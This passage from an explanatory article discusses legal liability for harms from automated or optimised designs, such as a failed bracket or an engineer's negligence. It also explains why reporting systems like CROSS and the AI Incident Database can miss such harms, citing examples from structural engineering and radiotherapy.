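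The engineer's work is a service, so the directive does not normally cover it. If she is an employee, the visitor will usually pursue her employer. If she is an independent consultant, he would have to prove negligence, meaning she took less care than a competent engineer should. Professional guidance can count against her, and NSPE's opinion would make it difficult to argue that a cursory look at an automated design is normal practice.

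The clinic did not make the bracket, but it has a duty to keep its premises reasonably safe. It might be liable if staff had seen the bracket bend and left it up. In the EU, it would also count as a manufacturer if it sold the bracket under its own brand. ActuIA emphasises this rule for companies that resell AI agents.

If more than one of these companies is liable, the directive lets the visitor claim his full loss from any one of them, and that company can try to recover a share from the others. A contract between the manufacturer and the software maker may settle how much each pays in the end, but it cannot reduce what the visitor receives.

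### Why incident reports miss these harms

Lawsuits deal with one injury at a time, and many end in private settlements. Engineers and hospitals also need shared records so they can recognise a pattern before more harm occurs.

In Britain, CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) collects confidential reports of collapses, near misses and worries from people who work on buildings and other structures. It removes identifying details, adds expert comments and publishes the reports. *The Structural Engineer*, published by the Institution of Structural Engineers, highlights one report about punching shear, in which a column breaks through a concrete slab. The report concerns slabs that support columns standing out of line with those below.

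The AI Incident Database collects public reports, largely from the press, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to include it.

CROSS and the AI Incident Database can easily miss harms from optimisation. An engineer who reports an overloaded slab to CROSS may not know whether a person or a program chose its thickness. The AI Incident Database depends on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it with AI. AlphaRoute says it used no AI for Louisville's routes, so a similar failure elsewhere might never be submitted. Mild harms spread over many people rarely make the news.

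CROSS could ask whether software chose the design and, if so, what the software was set to minimise. Asking would take little effort, and after some years the answers might show whether optimised structures have characteristic faults. They could not show whether optimised structures fail more often than others without a count of how many of each exist.

Hospital reporting systems mostly record departures from what clinicians intended, such as a dose to the wrong place. Dose to unlisted tissue is part of the plan, so it doesn't count as a departure, and the patient's nausea appears in the medical notes as a side effect. To find such harm, researchers have to compare the symptoms of many patients with the dose to tissue that nobody had outlined, as Rosenthal and colleagues did in Houston.
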